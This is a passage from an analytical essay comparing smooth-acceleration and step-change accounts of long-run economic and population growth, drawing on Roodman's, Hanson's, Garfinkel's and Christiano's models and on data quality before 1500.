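| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 | 1831 |
| World income per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 | 6822 BCE |
| French income per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 | 6674 BCE |

For population, B is about half of Kremer's estimate of 1.03. The difference in method probably doesn't explain the gap, because in Roodman's simulations Kremer's method overestimated B by only 0.02 on average. Roodman's series also starts later and includes almost thirty more years of falling population growth, and these differences probably matter more. His equation gives population growth of 1.2% for 2019, close to the actual 1.1%, so the date of 2175 is at least based on a realistic starting growth rate. That date has a standard error of 48 years and is about 150 years after von Foerster's doomsday. But population growth is still falling, whereas the equation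 has it rising from here on.

The income fits are much worse. Average income barely moved for most of the period and then rose sharply within a few generations, so only a very high B can match the sudden rise. That also makes earlier takeoffs likely, because any run of positive shocks soon leads to still faster growth. In the median simulated history, world income explodes around 6800 BCE, more than 8,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. The equation also gives income growth of nearly 8% for 2019, when the actual figure was 1.8%.

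Roodman expected his model to fit income per person poorly. The model describes something that people reinvest to produce more of itself. This describes total output reasonably well, but not income per person, which also depends on how many people share the output. French income is also a weak test because the series has only 21 observations and its two earliest values are world estimates. The poor fit still matters, because the model fits output before 1800 mainly through population and does not explain the rise in incomes since.

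### When is steady growth possible?

Roodman's main example of a model that assumes steady growth is the one Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, in which output depends on labour, capital and technology. People reinvest output in capital, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the model doesn't explain, and these rates keep the economy's growth steady.

He illustrates the alternative with an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can add four units to each input, which takes each from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output would rise 49-fold.

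With technology held at one unit, output in the same example would double every generation. So steady growth is possible without any input that grows at a fixed rate, but only if returns balance exactly. If land is scarce, doubling the other inputs less than doubles output, and growth fades. If technology improves as well, growth can speed up. Roodman claims that steady growth requires this exact balance whenever every input responds to output, and he is right about the mathematics.

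Roodman's fuller simulation shows how unstable such an economy can be. In it, people invest 25% of output in capital, 20% in sustaining the population, 4% in skills and 2.5% in technology, while land and other natural resources stay fixed. He ran it twice, with starting amounts of capital, skills and technology that differed by only 0.3%. In one run the economy stagnates for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800, while in the other it declines permanently.

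Roodman uses a single variable in his statistical model because all the inputs take off together near an explosion. This argument is much weaker for the long period of slow growth before takeoff. Modeling a Malthusian economy requires at least two variables, output and population, and Roodman concedes that a model with only one may fail to reproduce both the stagnation and the takeoff.

Whether an economy of this kind explodes depends on how strongly its inputs respond to output. Suppose output rises by 1% and stays there. Capital, skills and population each end up about 1% larger if they respond. Technology rises by 1/(1 − φ) per cent, where φ again measures how much existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The larger inputs then raise output further. If they raise it by more than 1%, growth feeds on itself and the economy can explode, but if they raise it by less, the economy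 can settle into steady growth.

In Roodman's example, capital, skills and population each have an exponent of 0.3, so a 1% increase in any of them raises output by 0.3%. For φ he uses −0.5, based on earlier work by Jones. Bloom and colleagues treated research as the work of people and adjusted research budgets for researchers' wages. Roodman's model treats research as spending, so he recalculated their figures using consumer prices instead, and φ fell from −2.1 to −3. The table shows how much a lasting 1% rise in output would raise output again, leaving out small side effects of technology on fertility and schooling.

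| Inputs that respond to output | φ = −0.5 | φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| technology, capital, skills and population | 1.57% | 1.15% |
| technology, capital and skills | 1.27% | 0.85% |

With all four inputs responding, growth accelerates even at a φ of −3, so Roodman can accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still predict an explosion. Ord describes the same effect in models of this family, where technology may seem to face falling returns in its own equation yet behave as if returns were rising once one solves all the equations together. The result depends on natural resources having a small share, which is 0.1 in the example. With a share of one-third, the 1.15% figure would drop to 0.92%.

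Taking population out of the loop also changes the answer, because at a φ of −3 the total falls below 1% and steady growth becomes possible. This fits Coefficient Giving's report, which argues that falling fertility broke the loop between output and population in about 1880, and that capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns. On this view, it is reasonable to model modern population as not determined by output, and Roodman's objection to building in a fixed growth rate is much weaker.

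In the example with a φ of −3, population growth of 1% a year still leads to output growth of 2%, or about 1% per person. At a φ of −2, the same population growth would give 4.5%. So the steady rate depends heavily on φ, which researchers know only roughly, and it lasts only while population growth is steady.

Roodman's fit can't determine the value of φ. He converts his B of 0.55 into a φ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, and concludes that over the long run ideas have not clearly become harder to find. But the conversion assumes that natural resources never hold growth back, which is strange for economies based on farming. In Jones and Romer's model, where land is scarce, the same B implies a negative φ.

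## Did growth speed up smoothly or in a few jumps?

Growth in the nineteenth century outpaced Roodman's smooth curve. This is also when growth jumped, according to the step-change account. Hanson had put that account into equations twenty years before Roodman's work, calling each era of steady growth, such as farming, a growth mode.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson fitted his model to 54 estimates of world output between two million BCE and 2000. He used De Long's preferred series but replaced its figures for the years before 10,000 BCE with the two that Roodman later questioned, so only two of the 54 points cover nearly two million years of hunting and gathering. De Long's series also includes a fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods, which makes growth since 1800 faster than in Roodman's data.

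Hanson's first model adds together several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. A quantity that starts tiny but grows fast has little effect on the total for a long time, then overtakes the others and determines how fast the total grows. The fit was visibly poor with three quantities but good with four. However, one of the four, which doubles every 58 years, matches no obvious stage of history. Hanson thought it served only to make the change from farming to industry more gradual, because the growth rate of a plain sum can't change slowly enough.

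He preferred a second model, with three modes and an extra constant for each transition that sets how gradual it is.

| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Doubling time, preferred model | When it became the largest part (preferred model) | Growth in output due to the mode (preferred model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 190-fold |
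| Unnamed | 58 years | not included | not included | not included |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 580-fold so far |

In the preferred model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. The abstract of Hanson's later version (December 2000) rounds this to a general pattern in which each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the last.

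The pattern depends heavily on the figures for the hunting era. A mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quotes estimates from an earlier draft in which output doubled every 130,000 years during the hunting era and grew only about 39-fold, after a still slower mode. The draft's estimates for farming and industry were almost the same as those in the table. So changes in the early data have little effect on the doubling times of the last two modes, but they weaken the similarity between all three.

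Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for his preferred model, 1.8% for the four-term sum and 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. He fitted the logarithm of output, so these percentages probably refer to logarithms, and the errors in output itself must be larger. In Kremer's figures, for instance, population did not grow between 200 and 400 CE, while output that doubled every 860 years would have grown by 17%. Hanson noticed waves like this, lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, but did not try to model them.

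Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicts a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. His preferred model predicts only a 22-fold rise, because it has industry becoming the larger part of the economy around 2060 instead of 2020. The sum's prediction is impressive, but it is a single number, and Hanson did not test the hyperbolic curve in the same way.

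### How sudden were the transitions?

The preferred model combines an old mode and a new one like this:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is a plain sum. A higher a makes the switch more sudden, and a value close to 0 makes it very slow. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form and use it to describe how easily one thing can replace another. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He explains the difference by arguing that farming competed with hunting for land and labour and so replaced it, while farming and industry helped each other. For example, better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

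The formula makes the economy's growth rate a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with the weight moving gradually from old to new. Hanson's estimates imply that the weight on farming took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90%, and that the same change for industry takes about 430 years, from shortly after 1800 to the 2230s. So in the best-known model of growth in jumps, the growth rate rises steadily for centuries rather than jumping suddenly around 1800.

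The table shows the growth rate that Hanson's estimates imply for the middle of each period. Rates for periods after 1820 exclude the 0.7 percentage points a year that De Long's allowance for new goods adds when spread evenly over two centuries.

| Period | Actual growth in Roodman's series, % a year | Hanson's preferred model | Roodman's model (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
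| 1820–1870 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Hanson's curve is closer to actual growth than Roodman's model in every period except the earliest. But it has the advantage of eight adjustable constants to Roodman's four, and it uses the date to predict growth, while Roodman's model uses only the size of the economy. Both models predict too much growth in the 2010s.

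Much less is known about the transition to farming. With only two data points before 10,000 BCE, it is hard to tell from the fit whether the change took 2,400 years or ten times as long. Hanson later moved away from the idea of a sharp transition. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects the change from foraging to farming to have been about as smooth as the change to industry, with growth accelerating from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. That is far slower than his own estimate of 2.4 implies.

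### The case for one transition

Garfinkel defends a looser version of the step-change account, one that does not require growth to have been exponential before the Industrial Revolution. In a comment on his own review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues that how growth worked changed around that time, because some barrier fell or some new feedback loop started. Of the alternatives to smooth acceleration, he thinks the most likely is that growth was irregular within each era, with a rough limit on how fast it could go.

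His main reason is that the economies were so different. Before industrialization, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Watermills and windmills helped, but nobody could store their power or send it elsewhere. Most production was farming, and scarce land held it back. Goods and news travelled no faster than ships and animals. Most people had no schooling and little freedom, many modern financial and legal institutions did not exist, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth.

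He also points to South Korea, whose economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, although the two countries started out alike in many ways. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth down for decades, and growth can surge after they improve. Garfinkel suggests that every country before the Industrial Revolution may have faced similar obstacles. The comparison is only partly convincing, because South Korea could copy technology from richer countries. A frontier economy has nobody to copy, so removing an obstacle there might produce a much smaller surge.

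A better argument is that the Industrial Revolution happened in such a small place. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people and a similar level of development, made hardly any technical progress in the same period. If growth depends mainly on the number of people having ideas, Britain was an unlikely place for it to speed up.

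The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote the most detailed reply to Garfinkel's review, treats this as noise. In a model like Roodman's, random shocks can easily shift a takeoff by 500 years, so Christiano doesn't find it very surprising that Europe took off first, and he thinks China might well have followed within a few centuries. Garfinkel answers that China does not seem to have been heading toward a takeoff. By one set of estimates, its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. China's population grew very fast in the eighteenth century, but historians attribute much of that growth to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. This evidence counts against an imminent Chinese takeoff, though it can't show what would have happened over another 500 years.

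### Too many constants and too many causes

Christiano's first objection is that a model with three exponentials has too many constants. Each constant could have taken many values, so any particular combination is less likely in advance than a particular version of a simpler model. A model with twice as many constants should also fit the data better even if it is wrong.

That is a good general rule, but it isn't enough to overturn Hanson's result. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a standard score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each added constant. With 54 observations, the penalty is about 4 points per constant. Hanson's preferred model has five or six more constants than a simple hyperbolic curve, so its penalty is 20 to 24 points larger. Cutting the typical error from 10% to 1.7% improves the score by about 190 points.

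Hanson's calculation treats each error as independent, but shocks carry over into later growth, so it would count one plague or early invention as a new error at every later date. His 10% figure is good evidence against a perfectly smooth hyperbolic curve, but nobody in the debate believes growth followed one. Christiano was defending acceleration with random shocks, as in Roodman's model, and Hanson never tested that.

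Christiano also says that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 very badly. This is true if the economy switches abruptly from one constant growth rate to another, because the rate would then not have changed since the switch, whereas in Roodman's series it was still rising in the 1960s. The comparison of growth rates shows that the objection does not work against Hanson's preferred model, in which the transition takes 430 years. But during such a long transition, growth looks very much like smooth acceleration, so even good modern data can't do much to distinguish the two.

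Garfinkel sees no reason to expect a clean switch in the world total, since industry reached different countries at different times. He adds that even fairly recent figures are uncertain. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

Christiano's last main objection is that the many differences Garfinkel lists between farming and industrial economies would cause a jump only if they arrived together. If they arose independently, some early and some late, their effects would average out into gradual change. Christiano accepts that farming is different, because it has one obvious cause. If total food is what people find plus what they grow, and only the amount they grow is increasing, growth picks up once that amount becomes large.

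Garfinkel replies that the changes did arrive within a few centuries, whatever the reason, and that some of them caused others. He gives the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example:

- Expanding trade made England's textile industry boom and pushed up wages.
- High wages made it worthwhile to invent machines that saved labour, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them.
- Work in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate, which helped them develop the new technology.

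This is a plausible way for several changes to come together, but it doesn't describe a single leap. Growth had already picked up between 1500 and 1800, and Garfinkel agrees that coal hardly mattered then. He attributes much of that earlier surge to wider trade and new crops, so his history has at least two boosts with different causes, spread over three or four centuries. Christiano asks why the supposed tipping point is what needs explaining if growth was already speeding up before it.

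### Where do new modes come from?

Roodman's objection is more theoretical. In his growth equation, the economy's present size determines what happens next, while a sum of exponentials like Hanson's gives only the size of each part at each date. Roodman grants in his technical paper that a simple system of linear equations can produce such a sum, but Hanson doesn't build one. Taken literally, Hanson's model also implies that every later revolution was already under way two million years ago, among what Roodman calls our "ape-like ancestors", and took a long time to show.

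The arithmetic supports him. In the four-term sum, industry doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest part of the economy in 1903. Going back from there to 4700 BCE, when farming took over, industry halves about 440 times, to less than 10⁻¹³⁰ of its 1903 size, which is too small to be an economic activity.

But the model would fit equally well if a new mode started at any time before it became large enough to notice. Hanson suggests that science may have been the fast-growing part of the modern economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Christiano similarly describes apparent jumps as what happens when a small group has been outgrowing everyone else for a while. In another comment on the review, the economic historian Anton Howes explains why such a group can go unnoticed. An astonishing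 improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

Hanson offers two possible verbal explanations for why new modes appear when they do. A mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level before it can work, or the number of chances to discover one may rise with the size of the economy. The second idea is close to the smooth view. If a bigger economy finds new modes sooner, the jumps in growth get closer together, and over a long enough timescale they look like one acceleration. The French writer François Meyer proposed something similar in 1947. Roodman cites Meyer's four dates for upswings in human history, 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE, and each gap between them is about 40% as long as the one before. Meyer chose only four dates and Roodman calls his explanation pseudoscientific, so the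 pattern illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it.

Roodman says he has seen no compact theory that produces a series of jumps. Garfinkel answers that economists have several models of a single jump. In one kind, farming and industry are both possible ways to produce things, and industry takes over once technology is good enough to make it profitable. Both are right, since a theory of one transition doesn't explain why an earlier one happened.

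Despite his criticism, Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because output in 1820 was unlikely under his own model. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also allows for a mixture, in which some periods accelerate smoothly and others look like separate modes. One example is the three-phase population curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. If its first phase, of exponential growth, had continued, there would be about 0.2 billion people today. At the other extreme, Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, fits hyperbolic curves to world and regional output and reports no takeoff from stagnation. That is hard to reconcile with Roodman's 1820 result, because his model also assumes smooth acceleration.

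### Years or doublings?

Part of the disagreement is about how much each period should count. One commenter on the review traced this to different starting assumptions. If big changes in the growth rate are equally likely in any year, every year of history is equally informative, which is how Garfinkel's regressions treat the data. If they are equally likely in each doubling of output, as Christiano assumes, a doubling that took twenty years is as informative as one that took two thousand.

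Roodman's series shows how much this matters:

| Period | Share of the years | Doublings of output | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 83% | 5.6 | 36% |
| 1–1820 | 15% | 3.2 | 21% |
| 1820–2019 | 2% | 6.6 | 43% |

The thousands of years of slow growth that make later growth look exceptional are a short stretch when counted in doublings, since output doubled only about three times between the year 1 and 1820. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about 3.4-fold over those doublings, and a few bad population figures could hide that rise. Christiano can therefore agree that the data for 1 to 1500 are nearly worthless and still favour smooth acceleration.

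Counting doublings also weakens Christiano's case, though, because output has doubled about three times since 1960 while growth has slowed. By this method, those six decades should be about as strong evidence against acceleration as eighteen centuries without it would be, and the recent data are far better. Christiano accepts that the slowdown is unlikely in a smoothly accelerating economy, but notes that it would be unexpected under Hanson's model too.

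Counting in either doublings or years assumes something about what drives growth. Doublings are the natural unit if growth depends on the size of the economy, as in the smooth view, and years are the natural unit if jumps come from outside events such as a change in climate. Erdil (2022), in *Phase transitions and AGI*, treats history as a series of separate transitions with random waits between them, and a commenter replies that one curve is enough in Kremer's model. Such arguments can't settle whether growth sped up smoothly or in jumps until someone states how long the waits should be.

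### What a fair test would need

In his comment on the review, Roodman explains why a curve that seems to fit the data proves little. A model defined only as a curve plus some error fits any data, because the error can absorb whatever the curve misses. Each side therefore has to specify what kind of errors it expects before anyone can calculate how probable the actual data are under each model.

A fair test of smooth acceleration against a few jumps would give both models the same random shocks, which carry over into later growth, and the same separate allowance for errors in the ancient figures. It should penalize the jump model for every constant, including the dates of the jumps, which people chose after seeing the data. It should also check how well each model predicts later periods from earlier ones. Researchers should try the test on simulated histories where the answer is known, because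 a few dozen rough observations may not be enough to distinguish the two views.

An estimate of B above 0 for the whole of history doesn't show that growth sped up smoothly. Garfinkel points out that if output didn't grow at all until 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, a regression would still find B significantly above 0. Christiano expects Roodman's model to outperform a piecewise exponential one on China's population, with realistic noise in both, but he offers this only as a prediction.

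Some work since 2020 comes close to such a test. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), which is mainly about the number of scientific publications, also divides the history of Britain's GDP into exponential segments and compares models with different numbers of segments by BIC, where lower is better. The score falls from 28 with one segment to −882 with two, −996 with four and −1,122 with six, and a model with seven fits best. These scores rule out a single constant growth rate for Britain, and two constant rates are not enough either. But approximating a smoothly rising growth rate would also take many segments, and the comparison does not include a hyperbolic model.

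Other economists have tested how productivity grows, meaning how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a roughly fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. That would be a B of −1 in the growth equation, so percentage growth slows within each era. It speeds up only at rare breaks, which he dates to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again find that the additive model beats the exponential one, even when they initially treat the additive model as unlikely. These results favour jumps over smooth acceleration for productivity, though neither comparison includes an accelerating model. Total output also depends on population and capital.

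Philippon suggests that the breaks may be random, with about a 0.5% to 1% chance each year. The blog The Roots of Progress calls this unsatisfying because growth has sped up so much over the long run. At those odds, we would expect 60 to 120 breaks since 10,000 BCE. Either nearly all of them were too small to notice, or breaks used to be much rarer or weaker, which would mean that some underlying process was accelerating.

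## Does the acceleration survive doubts about the figures before 1500?

Smooth acceleration and a single jump around the Industrial Revolution look much the same over the last two or three centuries. They differ mainly over the farming era. If growth accelerated smoothly, it should have been clearly faster in the Middle Ages than in the early millennia of farming, whereas a single jump gives no reason to expect a rise before 1500. The most useful evidence for choosing between them therefore comes from the centuries before 1500, where the data are worst.

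### How much depends on the figure for 1 CE

McEvedy and Jones's atlas gives a world population of about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population grew by 0.037% a year before 1 CE and by 0.061% a year after it, which looks like acceleration. But if the population in 1 CE was 50% higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slows down instead.

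An even smaller error would remove the acceleration. If there were 231 million people in 1 CE, 36% more than in the atlas, growth would be 0.041% a year in both periods. HYDE's estimate for 1 CE is almost exactly 231 million, and the atlas's is at the very bottom of the published range.

Errors in the other two figures matter less. They would remove the acceleration only if the figure for 10,000 BCE were about ten times too high or the true total for 1500 were about 300 million. Historians know the population of 1500 better than that of 1 CE, though still not well. Guinnane notes that estimates for North America north of Mexico before European contact range from 1.2 to 6.1 million.

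The growth equation can be used to measure how much acceleration the three totals contain. If population follows the equation, population raised to the power −B falls by the same amount every year. With population in millions, the atlas figures fit a B of 0.2, which makes this quantity 0.758 in 10,000 BCE, 0.358 in 1 CE and 0.298 in 1500. It falls by 0.04 per thousand years both before and after 1 CE. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the 1 CE population.

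| Population in 1 CE | Growth before, % a year | Growth from 1 to 1500, % a year | B that fits the three totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million | 0.029 | 0.116 | 0.56 |
| 170 million (the atlas) | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.20 |
| 231 million | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 255 million | 0.042 | 0.034 | −0.09 |
| 330 million (highest published) | 0.044 | 0.017 | −0.49 |

Roodman estimates a B of 0.56 for population since 10,000 BCE. That value would require a population of only 75 million in 1 CE, less than half the lowest published total. This doesn't refute his model, because plagues and other bad luck could have held growth back for fifteen centuries. But even the atlas, whose figure for 1 CE favours acceleration, shows much less acceleration before 1500 than the fits to the whole of history do.

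Even if growth was slowly accelerating during the farming era, a B of 0.2 is too small to explain most of the later increase in population. If the trend up to 1500 had continued, there would be about 610 million people today instead of 8.3 billion.

The result also depends on where the series starts. Kremer's table, which draws on the same atlas, has 5 million people in 5000 BCE. From then until 1 CE, population grew by 0.071% a year, faster than the 0.061% of the next fifteen centuries. The acceleration in the atlas therefore comes from the first five thousand years, when population supposedly rose from 4 million to only 5 million.

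In HYDE, growth rises more gently and steadily. Its central figures give growth of 0.029% a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, 0.050% from then to 1 CE, and 0.055% from 1 CE to 1700. These rates also imply a B of roughly 0.2, though HYDE's margins of error are wide enough that there could be no rise at all, or one several times larger. The agreement with the atlas means little, since HYDE took many of its figures from the atlas.

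In Roodman's series, output accelerates somewhat more than population because average income rises by a third between the years 1 and 1500. The same calculation gives a B of about 0.27 for output. But the rise in income rests on Maddison's benchmarks, which are largely judgements.

### Running growth backwards

Christiano, who defends smooth acceleration, accepts much of this criticism. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he says that the figure for 1 CE could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two or more, which is enough to rule out any conclusion about growth rates before or after that date. He still thinks the data provide some evidence about the farming era as a whole.

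He first assumes there was no acceleration. Suppose the world grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years. It would then have grown 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000-fold, before 1 CE. That is far too much, even allowing for very poor data, so growth must have been slower before 1 CE than after it.

Christiano adds that the argument becomes much weaker if growth after 1 CE was slower. If the world only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same method gives growth of about 100-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which he finds far more plausible. The table shows the implied world population in 10,000 BCE in each case.

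| Growth after 1 CE | Implied growth from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Implied population in 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold by 1700 (Christiano) | 13,000-fold | 13,000 |
| 3.6-fold by 1700 (population in Roodman's series) | 1,800-fold | 90,000 |
| 2.5-fold by 1500 (the atlas) | 450-fold | 380,000 |
| Twofold by 1500 (Christiano) | 100-fold | 2.1 million |
| 1.7-fold by 1500 (the atlas, with 1 CE raised by half) | 30-fold | 8.5 million |

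Fivefold growth is about right for output up to 1700, but population grew only 3.6-fold. The choice of end date matters even more. Between 1500 and 1700, population grew by 0.18% a year, three times as fast as in the previous fifteen centuries. Garfinkel attributes much of that growth to crops from the Americas, whose arrival he regards as a one-off event. Stopping in 1500 avoids this problem, and the implied populations at the bottom of the table are then within about a factor of two of the usual estimate of 4 million.

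So the backward calculation supports faster growth after 1 CE only if we trust the atlas's figure for that date or count the two centuries after 1500. Garfinkel also objects that one unusually fast millennium could be chance. He would rather fit a model that allows for both steady and accelerating growth, and test whether the data reject steady growth.

Christiano also points out that discarding the figures for 1 to 1500 removes some evidence of acceleration but also one of the main pieces of evidence against it, because growth in those centuries was slower than smooth acceleration would predict. He concludes that doubts about the data should make people less certain but not shift them far towards either view. That is reasonable for someone who already had good grounds for expecting acceleration, but it also means that the farming-era figures don't provide those grounds.

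### Why Roodman's estimate barely moves

Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient output figures could have produced his result. In one test he lowered every figure according to HYDE's margin of error for its date, and in another he raised them. The first test cut output by 63% in 10,000 BCE and by 53% in 1 CE, and the second multiplied it by 2.7 and 2.1 for the same years.

| Version of the data | B | Median explosion date |
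|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Ancient output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Ancient output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Each change moves B by less than 0.1. Roodman concludes that his estimates are not sensitive to the scaling, and that using De Long's series affects them more but doesn't change the overall picture. This is good evidence that B is above zero for the whole period from 10,000 BCE to the present.

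The tests are much less conclusive about the farming era. Lowering the ancient figures raises growth between 1 and 1500 from 0.08% to about 0.11% a year and hardly changes growth before 1 CE. The farming era then shows more acceleration, but the estimate of B falls. Raising the ancient figures cuts growth after 1 CE to about 0.05% a year, so the farming era shows less acceleration, but the estimate of B rises.

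This happens because lower ancient figures mean that the economy has grown by a larger multiple since antiquity, so the large rise in growth rates since 1800 is spread over more doublings. The estimate depends so heavily on modern growth that a change in the farming-era pattern can move it in the wrong direction.

Both tests also move all the ancient figures in the same direction, so neither shows what happens if the figure for 1 CE is too low and its neighbours are right, which is the error most likely to create a false acceleration. De Long's series doesn't provide this check, because it uses the same atlas for population and differs from Roodman's mainly in income per person.

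Regions that had no contact with each other before 1500 could provide separate tests. Roodman considered this but decided the data were too poor. For the Americas, McEvedy and Jones give only seven estimates between 10,000 BCE and 1500, four of them from before 4000 BCE. Eurasia has better coverage, but it dominates the world total, so fitting it separately would hardly change the result.

### Fits that stop in 1700

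Garfinkel ran a more direct test by fitting the growth equation only to the population figures up to 1700. His interval for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not reject steady exponential growth (B = 0), but the interval excludes Kremer's value of 1.

Garfinkel said that, with accurate data, he would count the period from 5000 BCE to 1700 as consistent with the acceleration view if its B was not significantly below 0.5. His interval for B in the data up to 1700 just reaches 0.5, so the result is close to the borderline. Kremer pointed out that random errors in the population figures bias such a regression against acceleration.

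He used ordinary random errors rather than shocks that carry over into later growth as in Roodman's model, and he warned that a better method might give a different answer. He gave the result little weight either way because the data are so unreliable. Christiano also objected to the method, arguing that comparing widely spaced dates adds less noise than a regression on yearly growth rates.

Whether to drop the modern figures depends on the question. Garfinkel wanted to test Kremer's theory. Competing theories also predict the modern rise but differ from Kremer's on the centuries before it, so the early data are nearly all that matter for that test. Someone who only wants to project a trend forward has no reason to discard the modern figures, which are the best data.

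*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* fits a curve to population before 1700, which gives another estimate of B. The fitted growth rate has a constant part and a part that rises with population, and the two become equal around 1191, at 390 million people. By 1500 the fitted rate is about 0.08%, a little more than double its level in 10,000 BCE. Population rose more than a hundredfold over the same period, so B again averages only about 0.2. This isn't independent confirmation, because the curve is based on HYDE's figures.

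Cold Takes calls past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair for the full period. For the years before 1700, the fits are compatible with no or modest acceleration, and they make a B of 1 unlikely unless the figures are badly wrong.

### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can look for population growth without relying on the atlas, by using radiocarbon to estimate the ages of the charcoal, bones and other organic waste that people left behind. More people leave more waste, so a rise in the number of dated remains from a region suggests that its population was growing.

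According to *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates*, the amount of waste rises reliably with population but less than proportionally. If that relation stays the same over time, radiocarbon dates understate every growth rate by the same factor, so they can still show whether growth sped up. But older remains are more likely to have decayed, so the number of dates would rise towards the present even if the population stayed the same size.

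The regional series that Garfinkel gathered in his review often show isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which the studies usually link to the start of intensive farming in that region. In Christiano's summary of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, average population may have doubled about every 2,000 years over that period. If so, doubling times of 500 to 2,000 years after 1 CE might not reflect a real change.

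Christiano has three doubts about this evidence:

- When people take up farming, they change how they live and what they leave behind. The number of dates could rise for that reason, with no faster growth in population.
- The supposed turning point comes at a different time in each region, and farming often began there earlier. Researchers may have chosen the start of "intensive" farming by looking for the moment when growth picked up.
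- He tried fitting curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated smoothly with random shocks. Two unrelated curves joined together often fitted these well too, so a good fit doesn't prove a break.

Garfinkel conceded that he didn't know how researchers had defined intensive farming. He thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for choosing between the two views. He had also hoped to use genetic estimates, but another commenter explained that the breeding population can shrink while the total grows, and Garfinkel agreed that the estimates probably couldn't show how total population had grown.

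Roodman, by contrast, called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of the review. He took it as a sign that farming, like industry, brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* partly answers Christiano's first doubt by using skeletons from cemeteries to check the radiocarbon record. A growing population has more children, so young people make up a larger share of its burials. This share shows no trend among hunter-gatherers, then indicates about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, followed by nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. Its typical value rises from 0.16 before farming to 0.27 after, a significant difference.

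Radiocarbon dates from the central Mediterranean show a similar burst. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that population rose markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked about 600 years later.

So in these two regions growth rose long before 1500 but didn't keep rising. That pattern is closest to Garfinkel's picture of irregular growth within each era, and fits neither smooth acceleration nor a farming era of steady exponential growth. The world total could still have grown more smoothly, because farming reached different regions thousands of years apart and their bursts of growth would have overlapped.

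Christiano agrees that zero growth before farming, as opposed to very slow growth, would undermine the case for continuous acceleration. The cemetery evidence can't distinguish between the two, because growth of 0.01% a year would hardly affect the share of young skeletons, yet it would multiply a population by 2.7 in 10,000 years.

Research on other continents suggests that hunter-gatherer populations sometimes grew for long periods. *A model of long-term population growth* reports roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent over about the last 11,000 years, whether people farmed or not. Declines interrupted this growth, and some populations fluctuated around the same size for centuries or even a few millennia. Farming brought a further burst of growth, but births and deaths moved back towards balance within a few centuries. These findings do not show growth rates rising steadily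 before 1500.

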